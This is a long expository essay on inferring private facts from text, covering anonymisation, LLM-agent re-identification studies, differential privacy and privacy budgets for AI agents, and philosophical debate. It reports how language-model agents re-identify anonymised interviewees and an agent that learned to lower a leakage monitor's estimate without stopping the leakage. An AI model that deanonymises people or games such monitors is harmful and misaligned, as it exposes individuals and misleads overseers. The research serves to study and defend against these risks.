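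One defence of disclosure-level rules is that they block the easiest route, which causes most of the harm. Anyone can read a diagnosis in an email, while few people could infer kidney failure from a dislike of bananas. Any adequate rule does need a check of this kind, because a rule against letting readers infer a secret must also forbid releasing the secret itself.

A rule on single disclosures works well when the secret is statistically independent of everything else a recipient can learn. Card numbers and passwords come close to this, provided that nobody releases them in fragments. Even if a thief knows which bank issued a 16-digit card and can calculate the final check digit, about a billion numbers may remain possible, and Ines's timetable and diet do not narrow them down. Her timetable and diet do hold clues to her illness, because it affects where she goes, when she is free and what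 she eats. Health, religion, income and relationships are usually linked to other information in this way.

For these more connected secrets, the rule helps mainly by making the recipient work harder, and that benefit shrinks as inference gets easier. A rule may also give people false confidence. Ines might have told her assistant less if she had not believed her instruction would keep her illness private.

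### Does combining public facts reveal anything new?

Another reply is that combining public facts cannot reveal anything new, because whatever follows from them was already available. This is correct in a strictly logical sense, since a valid deduction adds nothing that its premises did not already imply. A reader who has already combined the facts also learns nothing from a second person who does the same.

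But privacy depends on what people actually know. A reader who sees the number 8,051 doesn't know that its prime factors are 83 and 97 until he works them out. Similarly, Ben's colleague doesn't know whether Ben attends the HIV clinic until he compares the appointment with the timetable. His probability that Ben attends is ½ before the comparison and 0 or 1 afterwards, even if both facts were on public websites. People also rarely have all the public facts about a person and must find them first, which is why the US Supreme Court distinguished scattered court records from a compiled file.

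In a real example from the dossiers by Paleka and colleagues, comparing the two timelines exposed a volunteer's affair. The volunteer had believed until then that the affair was well hidden, so the comparison revealed something new.

The reply has some force against the narrower claim that an assistant can keep an inference secret by declining to make it. If the facts are public, someone else can still combine them, so the assistant's refusal protects the person only to the extent that others lack the time, skill or interest to do so. The logic does not settle the moral question of whether combining the facts also wrongs the person.

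## Does removing or rewriting revealing details protect people?

People can change a text before publishing or sending it, so that readers have fewer details to combine. A program can delete listed identifiers such as names and dates, the writer can reword the revealing parts, or a language model can look for clues and rewrite them. Researchers have tested all three methods against language models, and more recently against agents that search the web.

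### Deleting names, places and dates

Suppose Ines writes this for a patients' newsletter:

> I'm Ines Duarte. Since March 2024 I've had dialysis in Northgate three afternoons a week, so I fit my negotiation workshops around it. The managers at the shipyard were kind and moved their course to Tuesdays and Thursdays.

The usual tools rely on named-entity recognition, in which a program labels words as people, places, organisations or dates. If the newsletter replaces each of these with its label, readers see:

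> I'm NAME. Since DATE I've had dialysis in PLACE three afternoons a week, so I fit my negotiation workshops around it. The managers at the shipyard were kind and moved their course to DATE and DATE.

The program has removed everything on its list, but a reader can still learn that the writer teaches negotiation and gave a course at a shipyard. Few people fit both details, and the shipyard may have announced the course online. Anyone who finds the announcement also learns about the dialysis, which the program left in because an illness is not an identifier. Anthropic's redacted interviews with scientists had a similar weakness. The redaction removed names, advisers and paper titles but left descriptions of techniques and working habits, and Ko and colleagues matched six interviews to real people.

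*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured what such tools leave behind by simulating a reader who already knows three facts about someone. A program picked the cleaned record that best fitted those facts, and a language model compared it with the person's original record. A score of 0 means the reader recovered everything, and 1 means the reader recovered nothing. On patient descriptions from medical exam questions, text cleaned by Microsoft's commercial tool scored 0.26, which the paper reports as 74% of the information remaining. Untouched text scored 0.15, partly because the simulated reader sometimes picked the wrong record, so the tool raised the score by only 0.11. The exam patients are fictional, but real conversations with a chatbot gave the same two scores.

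### Rewording a text by hand

Writers might do better than a program, since they know what they want to hide. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 US adults. (PII is personally identifiable information, the kind that deletion tools look for.) Each participant read four short comments from the SynthPAI dataset and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Only one could be inferred from each comment. The researchers then told participants which one it was and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it.

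Participants rated the right attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

Their rewrites stopped the inference in 27.6% of cases. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded on 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in a prompt, succeeded on 24% when it substituted placeholders and 12% when it substituted vaguer words. The Rescriber figures cover only the 25 of the study's 32 comments (78%) in which it found anything to change, so they correspond to 6 and 3 successes.

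One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but the model could still infer Munich from the rest. A participant hid the city by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, and by leaving out the ornate halls. Another participant only changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", which did not hide that a writer drove a taxi.

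Paraphrasing of this kind was the most common strategy and the least successful. In a sample of 124 rewrites, it worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting the clue and 67% for making it more general. Wang and colleagues chose the sample to balance successes and failures, so these percentages are useful only for comparing strategies.

The 27.6% success rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary life, because the participants had just learned which attribute to hide. If noticing a leak and fixing it were independent, people would do both about 13% of the time, but they might notice more leaks in a text about themselves.

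### Letting a model attack the text first

Some of the researchers who ran the 2023 tests on Reddit users have since turned the same attack into a defence called adversarial anonymisation (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*). One model guesses the writer's attributes from the text and identifies the clues it used. A second model removes those clues or makes them vaguer. The process repeats on the new version until the first model can no longer guess anything or a set number of rounds is reached.

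Repeating the attack helps when a text contains several clues to the same fact. If someone writes that she was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is 25 now, either detail is enough to work out her age. If a tool deletes only one of them, readers can still work out her age from the other, and the next round of guessing would reveal this.

The researchers tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. It correctly guessed 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's tool had masked the comments. Adversarial anonymisation with GPT-4 lowered this to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. GPT-4 anonymised the comments less well in five rounds of rewriting without intermediate guesses than in two rounds with them.

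The rewritten text was also more usable. Fifty paid participants rated samples from both methods from 1 to 5. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average readability score was 0.89 for rewritten comments and 0.38 for masked ones. For keeping the original meaning, the scores were 0.73 and 0.47. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

Some of the remaining 41.6% are guesses that no rewriting could prevent. After the loop had removed every mention of one writer's sex, the attacker still guessed correctly that she was a woman because the comment was about lipstick. The method hid precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the city in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still named the country in 46.1%.

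Xin and colleagues tested the same method independently and got weaker results. It scored 0.53 on the exam patients and 0.46 on the chatbot conversations, roughly twice as high as Microsoft's tool but far from full protection. They attribute the shortfall to the loop's fixed list of eight attributes, such as age, income and location. The list doesn't include a patient's symptoms or drinking habits, so the first model does not check for them. The method also made the descriptions less useful. A language model answered 69% of the exam questions correctly with the original patient descriptions, 62% with the rewritten ones and 44% with none, so rewriting removed a little over a quarter of the accuracy gained from the descriptions.

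### Agents that can look things up

A guesser inside the loop has only the text and its own knowledge, while an agent can also search for the shipyard's announcement. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) anonymised 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection in several ways. An agent had already found a verifiable match for each interview, and they had three new agents try to re-identify the interviewees from the anonymised versions.

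They also built a method called AURA. A model first searches the web to learn which details of each interview could identify the speaker, and adds those to the eight standard attributes. AURA then masks the risky passages, writes several vaguer replacements and keeps the one that reveals the least private information. In the table, "information kept" is the share of fact pairs that a model could still recover, where each pair has one fact about the speaker and one about what they said.

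| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini-3-Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, Microsoft's free masking tool | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One short request to a model to anonymise | 12 of 53 | 18 of 53 | 11 of 53 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 11 of 53 | 12 of 53 | 10 of 53 | 66.3% |
| AURA (one version) | 2 of 53 | 7 of 53 | 2 of 53 | 76.1% |

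A single short request did nearly as well as the loop against two of the three agents, and it kept much more of the information. AURA's advantage seems to come mostly from searching for each person's unusual details, because versions restricted to the eight attributes let the agents identify 3 to 14 people. However, AURA's developers ran this test themselves, and with 53 interviews, even two identifications are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

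Nobody knows for certain who the speakers in those interviews were. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by simulating 822 interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on a Reddit board. GPT-5.4-mini invented conversations about AI at work from facts on these people's public web pages, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. The five best of fifteen systems then each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the speakers.

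These people all had public web pages and had chosen to publicise themselves, so the result is weak evidence about people with a small online presence. Among all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, the two studies verified matches for only 43 and 53, or about 4%, though there may be other matches they could not verify. Removing web pages would not fully protect the people in the simulated interviews either, because three models without web access still named 15% to 28% of them from what the models had learned in training.

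Wen and Li also tried instructing the attacking models not to identify anyone. On a smaller set of 143 interviews, this cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But 37% of the responses that withheld a name came from agents that had already retrieved it, and 58% still described the person in detail. Publishers also can't control what instructions readers give a model.

### Disguising a prompt

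Chatbot users have a different problem, because the company they want to hide from needs their prompt to answer it. *PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old in Mountain View who has recently been diagnosed with depression and asks for a therapist nearby. The prompt still reveals the illness if the user removes their age and town, and it no longer serves its purpose if they remove the mention of a therapist. In tests on real prompts without identifiers, GPT-4.1 could still attach an average of 1.93 labels from an advertising industry list of interests and demographics.

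PromptPET uses a small model on the user's own computer to decide how to handle each revealing detail. It can delete the detail, make it more general, swap it for a plausible alternative such as another city, or keep it and add a decoy. For example, if the user asks for a therapist, the program adds a request for a dentist and then removes the dentist from the reply. It recovered the answer to the real question in 97.6% of test cases. Learned rules for choosing among these actions gave 1.4 times as much privacy as simpler ways of choosing.

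Yang and colleagues tested only single prompts and left out companies that compare a user's prompts over time. Decoys are especially vulnerable to this comparison. If Ines asks about dialysis every week with a different decoy each time, the company can identify her real question just by checking which subject recurs.

### Later models can read the same text

These tests count a text as protected if a particular model fails to infer personal details from it. Adversarial anonymisation even stops rewriting once its own model can no longer infer them. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a more capable model or more background knowledge might still succeed. A published text also stays available, and its publisher can't revise the copies that other people have made.

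Wen and Li's results show how much the choice of attacker matters. They masked or edited the same 143 interviews, each of which at least one system had identified in its original form. In "learned redaction", a small model trained on records of earlier attacks picked the passages to remove. In "false details", a model replaced true facts with plausible false ones.

| Attacker | Original | Names and dates masked | Learned redaction | False details |
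|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0% | 26.6% | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 84.6% | 68.5% | 35.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1% | 79.0% | 50.3% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 85.3% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| Average of twelve systems | 75.1% | 62.0% | 35.1% | 34.2% |

In April 2025, a publisher who masked these interviews and tested them with the new GPT-4.1 Mini would have expected about one in four speakers to be identifiable. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified about four in five from the same masked text. Part of that gap comes from using a small model for the first test, since GPT-5 Mini, also from 2025, identified 68.5%. Testing with the strongest model available would have given a better estimate, but still an underestimate of the risk. False details had a further weakness, because several models detected the contradictions and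 treated them as transcription errors.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that any claim of privacy based on cleaning up text is "always outdated", though it accepts that removing some information reduces the risk by an unknown amount. Staab and colleagues point out that better models also make better anonymisers. This helps people who have not yet published their text, but not those who have already published text anonymised with an earlier model.

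### Is it enough to make an attack more expensive?

Partial protection might still be worthwhile if it makes an attack too costly. At $2 an attempt, within the range Lermen and colleagues reported, a drop in the success rate from 75.1% to 35.1% would raise the cost of each correct name from $2.66 to $5.70. The increase might reduce the gain from searching thousands of texts, but it would hardly deter an employer looking for one critic.

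The more important benefit is that some people cannot be identified for now. False details stopped all twelve attackers on 44 of the 143 interviews. At least one attacker succeeded on the other 99, or 69%, which is twice the attackers' average success rate. Someone with a strong reason to find a person can try several models, but would still have to work out which of the proposed names is right. Failed attempts can also harm other people. When agents had the right person in their search results but chose another answer, they usually named someone who had nothing to do with the interview.

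Yang and colleagues argue that decoys make profiling legally riskier as well as harder. A company can currently build profiles with little extra effort while answering prompts. If it had to strip out decoys first, it would be deliberately circumventing a privacy tool, which could expose it to liability. That risk may influence a large chatbot company, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous stalker.

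How useful a delay is depends on how long the information stays sensitive. A traveller who posts about next week's hotel needs protection for only a week or two, and a good rewrite may provide it. Ines's illness could matter to clients for years, and a witness to a crime may need protection for life. Libnanews' *IA and anonymity*, a news report on the 822 interviews, advises editors to agree with a witness on which details to remove, limit who sees the original and avoid pasting it into an outside service to test it. Ines's newsletter could leave out the shipyard and the negotiation workshops, and say only that a patient's clients had moved a course to suit her. Even a much better model could not recover the missing details from that sentence, but it might find them if Ines has told the same story elsewhere.

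## Can a privacy budget limit what others infer?

Masking or rewriting a text protects people only against readers like those it has been tested against. Differential privacy, which Dwork developed in response to her own impossibility result, gives a guarantee that does not depend on what readers know or how well they reason. It adds randomness to answers to limit how much any one person's data can change them. These limits add up in a known way across releases, so an organisation can cap the total privacy loss from everything it releases. This cap is called a privacy budget, and each release uses up part of it.

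### A bound on the odds

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) introduces the idea with a survey technique for asking about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each participant flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have engaged in the behaviour say "yes" three quarters of the time, and people who haven't say it a quarter of the time. A "yes" triples the odds that a participant has done it, which is far from proof. But if 30% of a large group say "yes", the researcher can double that figure, subtract 50 points and estimate that 10% have done it.

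Differential privacy generalises this. Let *x* and *y* be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be a program that gives partly random answers. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*].

The two databases can be swapped, so no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. By Bayes' rule, if someone already knows all the other records, an output can raise or lower their odds about the last one by at most a factor of e^ε. In the survey, ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. With ε at 0.1, one answer can raise the odds by at most 10.5%, which would take Mark's prior for kidney failure from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000.

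The randomness is essential. If a program without it gives different answers for two databases, then changing one record at a time to turn the first into the second must change the answer at some step. Someone who knows the other records can therefore learn something about the record changed at that step.

Further analysis of a differentially private answer can't weaken its guarantee, even with unlimited computing power. Dwork and Roth write that an analyst can't increase the privacy loss "simply by sitting in a corner and thinking". Better models make anonymised interviews easier to re-identify, but they don't change the bound on a differentially private release.

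### What a hundred answers cost

Exact totals can expose one person, as the team's pay totals exposed Priya's salary. For counts of people, a standard defence adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, each count is off by about 10 on average, so a difference of one between two counts reveals little about any one person.

An outsider could ask again and average the answers, which is why the loss has to accumulate. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. A hundred answers at 0.1 each total 10, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or 22,026. A result called advanced composition gives a lower total for long series, in exchange for a small probability δ that the bound fails. For *k* answers, the total is

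ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

With *k* = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, for a total of about 6.3, so the odds can grow by a factor of about 550. The square root appears because the losses from separate answers partly cancel out, since some answers point towards the truth and others away from it.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Total by addition | Total by advanced composition | Most that a 0.1% prior can become, using the lower total |
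|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | over 99.9% |

With fewer than 35 answers, simple addition gives the better bound. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) derives the exact rate at which the guarantee weakens and shows that some programs lose privacy that fast. Most lose less, so the last column shows upper limits on the loss rather than predictions of it.

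A disclosure-level rule keeps no such total, so it would approve each of the hundred answers without taking the others into account. The budget covers every combination of answers, because the inequality applies to the whole series as well as to each part. It also works across organisations. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that data holders don't need to coordinate to stop an attacker from learning private details by combining their releases. Ines's assistant had no such protection when the caterer forwarded her food list to Mark.

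This protection can make statistics much less accurate. Dwork and Roth imagine a man whose data enter 10,000 databases over his lifetime, run by people who may not know of one another. To keep his total privacy loss to about 1, each database needs an ε of about 1/801. The noise on a simple count would then average about 800 people. That would be tolerable in a national health survey, but a dialysis clinic with 200 patients would learn nothing from its own statistics. Dwork and Roth also stress that any method must sacrifice some accuracy, because overly accurate answers to too many questions eventually destroy privacy.

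### Harm to people who never took part

The inequality compares a world with a person's record in the database to one without it. It does not limit what anyone can learn from the database about people in general. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen just as much if she had never taken part, so the increase is not a privacy loss under differential privacy.

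Most attribute inference works the same way. Kosinski and colleagues used volunteers' data to learn how Likes relate to sexual orientation. They could have trained their model with differential privacy and a small ε, with some loss of accuracy, and it would still predict a stranger's orientation from his public Likes. Dwork and Roth state that learning such a correlation does not violate differential privacy. The guarantee protects volunteers from the consequences of contributing their data, but it does not protect the stranger from the model's predictions.

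One reason to draw the line here is that a rule against learning anything that changes beliefs about individuals would also forbid the finding about cancer. But someone who relies on a company's description of its model as "private" may expect protection from inferences, which the mathematics does not provide.

### Twins, families and other people's messages

Even for people in the database, the bound on odds applies to a recipient who knows all the other records, or whose beliefs treat people's records as independent. Relatives break that assumption. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, ask how much a recipient can learn when records are connected. They define inferential privacy with a parameter ν, which limits the change in odds directly:

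odds after the release ≤ e^ν × odds before it.

If everyone's data are independent, ν equals ε. Suppose that Athena and her identical twin, Adina, are both in the database and their records always match. A recipient who wonders whether Athena has a gene must compare a database where neither twin has it with one where both do. Those databases differ in two records, so ν is 2ε. With *n* people whose records always match, ν is *n*ε.

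Real connections are weaker, and for these Ghosh and Kleinberg prove a general bound. They measure how strongly people's records influence one another. If the total influence on any one person is at most *s*, and *s* is below 1, then

ν ≤ 2ε / (1 − *s*).

At *s* = 0.5 the bound is 4ε, and at *s* = 0.95 it is 40ε. When *s* is above 1, there may be no useful bound. When people's data tend to agree, as in families, even the ordinary method of adding noise to a total leaks as much as any program with the same ε can. A small increase in correlation can sometimes greatly increase what a recipient learns.

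To use this result, a regulator would choose a target for ν and then set ε low enough to meet it. That requires estimating *s*, and so making an assumption about the recipient's side knowledge, which differential privacy was meant to avoid. Other frameworks, such as Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish, restrict the recipient's possible beliefs in the privacy definition itself. The model Ghosh and Kleinberg use also covers several databases that hold different facts about the same person. Ines's calendar and diet would be strongly correlated in such a model, because one illness determines much of both.

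In ordinary writing, it is unclear what counts as one person's record. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* describes a woman, Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. A developer who trains a model on these messages could define a record as a word, a message or everything one user has written. The last definition gives the strongest protection, but it isn't enough for Alice. Deleting everything she wrote would still leave Bob's reply, in which he asks about custody of her children, and a later message in which he tells another friend about the divorce in a conversation she isn't part of.

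A developer can extend the guarantee to groups, but it weakens to *k*ε for *k* people, even though a secret is no less sensitive when more people are keeping it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before publishing. At ε = 0.1 per journalist, the bound for a secret they all mentioned would be 30, which allows the odds to grow about ten trillion times. Actual leakage is often much lower than the provable limit, according to the same paper.

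The choice of record matters for purchases too. Dwork and Roth describe a man who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops, which might lead an analyst to conclude that he has type 2 diabetes. If a shop protects each purchase with ε = 0.01, it can truthfully advertise that figure, but the bound for 260 weekly loaves together is 2.6, which allows a 13-fold change in the odds.

### A cap on what an agent's actions reveal

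Noise works best when the answer concerns many people, but Ines's assistant answers questions about one person. If it used the coin-flip method to tell Mark whether she is free on Monday afternoon, it would give the wrong answer a quarter of the time, and he might book a room for a workshop she can't attend.

An agent can sometimes protect a secret by choosing different actions. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) trains agents to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. One of the paper's motivating examples is a virtual assistant that sends emails and makes appointments while hiding facts such as its owner's relationship status. Withholding those facts from the assistant isn't enough, because it may act on other information that correlates with them.

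They measure leakage by mutual information, the average amount that an observer who sees the action *A* learns about the secret *U*:

*I*(*A*; *U*) = average of log₂[Pr(*u* given *a*) / Pr(*u*)].

A privacy budget can cap how much an observer learns about a secret, on average, from an agent's action at each step. This amount is zero if the agent's actions are independent of the secret. The agent maximises its total reward while staying within the cap. The limit holds even if the observer has unlimited computing power and knows fully how the agent works.

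In one experiment, an agent connects its owner to websites over ten steps. The owner has one of four internet addresses, and each address has a matching server that gives the fastest connection. An ordinary agent always picks the matching server, which reveals both bits of the address. The agent with the cap learned to buy a VPN in its first step, a service that makes every server work reasonably well, and then to use the same server whatever the address. Leakage fell to about 0.007 bits. A differentially private learning method with heavy noise still leaked about 0.16 bits and earned less reward, 7.5 compared with 8.1, because it made the agent's choices more random without teaching it to plan ahead.

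For Ines, the equivalent of the VPN might be an assistant that schedules every user's client work in the mornings, whether or not they are ill. Healthy users would lose some business, but free afternoons would no longer reveal who is ill.

Mutual information is an average, however, so it is a poor measure for rare secrets. If one person in 1,000 has kidney failure, an action that reveals with certainty whether someone has it provides only 0.011 bits on average, because for nearly everyone it confirms what an observer already expected. A cap of 0.02 bits sounds strict but would let an assistant expose every such patient. Differential privacy avoids this problem by bounding the worst case.

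### Why the charge depends on earlier replies

The main constraint in Cundy and Ermon's method applies to single steps, so it has the same weakness as a rule on single disclosures. They point out that an observer who sees the whole series of actions can learn at least as much as one who sees a single action. *adaPARL* (2023), a similar system for devices that adapt to their users, adjusts its limit over time but still applies it to each action separately.

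A budget should therefore cap the total, and the chain rule for mutual information shows how to divide that total into charges. For actions *A*₁ to *A*ₜ,

*I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ; *U*) = *I*(*A*₁; *U*) + *I*(*A*₂; *U* | *A*₁) + … + *I*(*A*ₜ; *U* | *A*₁, …, *A*ₜ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given that the observer has already seen". The agent would maximise its reward while keeping this sum below a budget *B*, so the amount each action adds to the sum depends on every earlier action. In the exclusive-or example, the first bit sent adds nothing and the second adds one full bit, whichever order they are sent in. Repeating an old reply word for word also adds nothing. Assigning a fixed amount to each action would give the wrong total in both cases.

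Cundy and Ermon offer a way to limit leakage over a whole series of actions, but it assumes that the observer also sees all the non-sensitive facts behind those actions. The resulting estimate of leakage is never too low, but it can be far too high, and an agent that treated it as the actual leakage might refuse many actions.

### Who estimates the charge?

The probability of kidney failure given a food list isn't known, so a program has to estimate it. Cundy and Ermon train a second model to guess the secret from the agent's actions, and calculate the leakage from how well it guesses. The theoretical cap holds against any observer, but an observer who guesses better than this model could learn more than the measured cap allows.

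In another experiment by Cundy and Ermon, an agent moved a particle around a plane while hiding one of its coordinates. The guesser modelled that coordinate with a bell curve and estimated that leakage fell to zero. A more flexible method found that the true leakage was rising in the later steps, as the real distribution moved away from a bell curve. The agent had learned to lower the guesser's estimate without stopping the leakage. Cundy and Ermon suggest using a more flexible model, which should help, but training would then push the agent towards leaks that the new model fails to detect.

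An assistant that estimates its own charges has a similar problem. If its model doesn't connect bananas with kidney disease, it will charge nothing for Ines's food list. A better model may later show that the charge should have been large, but by then the assistant has sent the email. The assistant also doesn't know what Mark has learned elsewhere. If he already has one of two bits that together reveal a secret, sending him the other reveals the whole secret, even though the assistant has no record of an earlier release. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it calculates charges from the amount of noise, without guessing about the reader.

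Resets can defeat either kind of budget. If an assistant may double a recipient's odds on a secret each month and the budget resets monthly, the odds could grow 4,096-fold in a year, raising a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 80%. A reset is reasonable only for secrets that expire, such as where Ines is this week. Separate budgets for each recipient have a similar problem, because three people who are each allowed a factor of two could reach a factor of eight by pooling what they learn. If they share one budget, any of them can use it up with pointless questions, and the assistant must then refuse everyone else.

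The program must also decide how much of the budget each disclosure uses without using the secret, as a simulatable auditor does. Otherwise the budget might run out sooner for ill users than for healthy ones, and the refusals would reveal who is ill.

### Budgets for working agents

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents built on language models, describes tracking a privacy budget across a whole session as an open problem. It reports that only a few methods address leakage through combination or inference over a session, and that these are the least mature. One option is to spend the budget once to create an artificial collection of documents that resembles the private one. An agent can then search the artificial collection freely.

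*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes RootGuard, which applies the same principle to numbers. Suppose a medical agent sends a patient's blood sugar to two services and adds fresh noise each time. The total privacy loss is 2ε, and a service that requests the value repeatedly can average the noise away. RootGuard instead adds noise to each source value once, stores the result and calculates everything else from the stored values. If a service requests the patient's body mass index, the agent calculates it from the noisy height and weight. Repeating a request returns the same answer and adds no privacy loss.

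The researchers tested this with eight diagnostic formulas and measurements from a US health survey. With fresh noise at ε = 0.1, an attacker's average error in reconstructing the source values fell from 10.2% after one query to 3.2% after 16. With RootGuard, it stayed at 11.9%. When both methods had the same total budget for a session, the average error in the formulas' results was 7.8% with RootGuard and 20.3% with fresh noise. These gains in privacy and accuracy come from different settings, because RootGuard achieved the better accuracy by putting less noise on the source values. The accuracy results were similar in 21,600 sessions run by GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, so an agent can apply the method reliably.

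RootGuard's guarantee is weaker than ε alone suggests, because it uses a variant of differential privacy that makes similar values harder to tell apart than distant ones. The tests divided each measurement's range into 1,000 steps and applied ε to each step. At ε = 0.1, two values a tenth of the range apart are 100 steps apart, so the output can shift the odds between them by a factor of up to 22,026 again. A service might not learn a patient's exact blood sugar, but it could often tell a healthy level from a dangerous one, which it needs to do to work out the patient's risk. RootGuard also relies on another program to identify every sensitive value correctly, and it cannot add numerical noise to facts that aren't numbers, such as a dislike of bananas.

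*PlanTwin* (2026) tests a budget that can run out. The system lets a remote language model plan a task without seeing the user's raw files. A gatekeeper program on the user's side releases selected fields and counts each one against a budget for the object it describes. Over 58 tasks without a reset, the average plan-quality score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. Losses were larger where tasks repeatedly used the same objects. In coding, the score fell from 0.753 to 0.520 as the gatekeeper began to withhold fields.

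Budgets of this kind limit how much an agent reveals about each object, but they don't measure what someone can infer from several objects together. If Ines's calendar, pharmacy and food list are three separate objects, Mark could work out that she has kidney failure while each is still well within its budget.

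## Does inferring a private fact wrong the person?

Anonymisation and privacy budgets are both meant to stop people from working out private facts. Philosophers disagree about whether working one out is wrong in itself. Suppose Nadia says in the office that she has gone off coffee, has cancelled a diving holiday and would rather not lead a project that ends in June. Her colleague Owen hears this from the next desk and works out that she is pregnant. She has told nobody at work. Owen doesn't tell anyone either, and he treats her exactly as before.

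### Is there anything wrong with knowing?

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson would probably have said that Owen did not wrong Nadia. In a 1975 article, *The Right to Privacy*, she argued that nobody has a right that others not know a given fact, but that a person can violate someone's right by how he gets the fact, for example by spying. A neighbour who builds a device that sees through walls violates nobody's right until he points it at a house. Owen only heard what Nadia chose to say in front of colleagues.

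Andrei Marmor, a philosopher of law, bases the right to privacy on people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. But he agrees with Thomson that a violation depends mostly on how someone obtained the information, so his theory could excuse Owen too.

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) defends this position. Mainz's Inference Principle holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever they want from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. His main example resembles Ines's situation. Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom infers the kidney failure by combining what Smith told him with what he learned from a textbook. If Tom did nothing wrong in learning either premise, Mainz argues, it is hard to see how combining them could be wrong.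 Mainz would also keep such inferences out of privacy law, whereas legal scholars writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2018) criticised that law for protecting inferences too little.

The principle covers only information obtained "legitimately". Suppose Tom had asked about the treatment because he knew what it would reveal and knew that Smith did not. Mainz says that Tom might then have obtained the information by deceit, in which case the principle would not cover him. For the same reason, it would probably not cover the chatbot that Staab and colleagues instructed to find out where people lived by making friendly talk about snow.

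Mainz also holds that someone who waives the right to privacy over some information waives it over everything that follows from that information. This is harder to accept, because it implies that when Nadia gave up any claim to secrecy about coffee, she also gave up her claim about the pregnancy, at least towards the colleagues who heard her.

### Can people give up privacy by accident?

Rumbold and Wilson argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018) that nobody can waive a right without meaning to. They begin with Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline. Radar scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed, without telling them, and alerted the user to signs of distress. Samaritans said that the tweets were public, so "user privacy is not an issue". Following a public outcry, it permanently withdrew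 the app nine days after the launch.

Rumbold and Wilson argue that people keep their right to privacy over facts that they did not know others could infer from what they made public, just as a driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in the car still owns the car. In their main example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to promote research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder. Brian, a geneticist, infers that she has it and tells the newspapers. They conclude that he violates her right to privacy. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would also infringe it just by trying to deduce the disorder from stories she told at a party.

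Owen would also infringe Nadia's right if he tried to work out whether she was pregnant when he had reason to think she wanted to keep that private. However, Rumbold and Wilson limit this duty. It lapses when nobody could fulfil it, and Owen may have been unable to avoid the thought. It does not cover facts that people rarely hide, so Rumbold and Wilson would allow researchers to detect flu from tweets. Other considerations can outweigh it, as when someone tells the family about a sister's job loss so that they can support her.

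Mainz objects that the duty would still be absurdly demanding. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican, and that he can't help applying this to people he meets. If his new neighbour wants to keep his politics private, Tim would have to look away from the neighbour's truck and cover his ears when the man boasts about it. Rumbold and Wilson could reply that a duty this burdensome lapses. Mainz thinks this reply fits badly with a strong right to privacy, but Rumbold and Wilson explicitly defend a fairly weak one, so his objection is less serious than he suggests.

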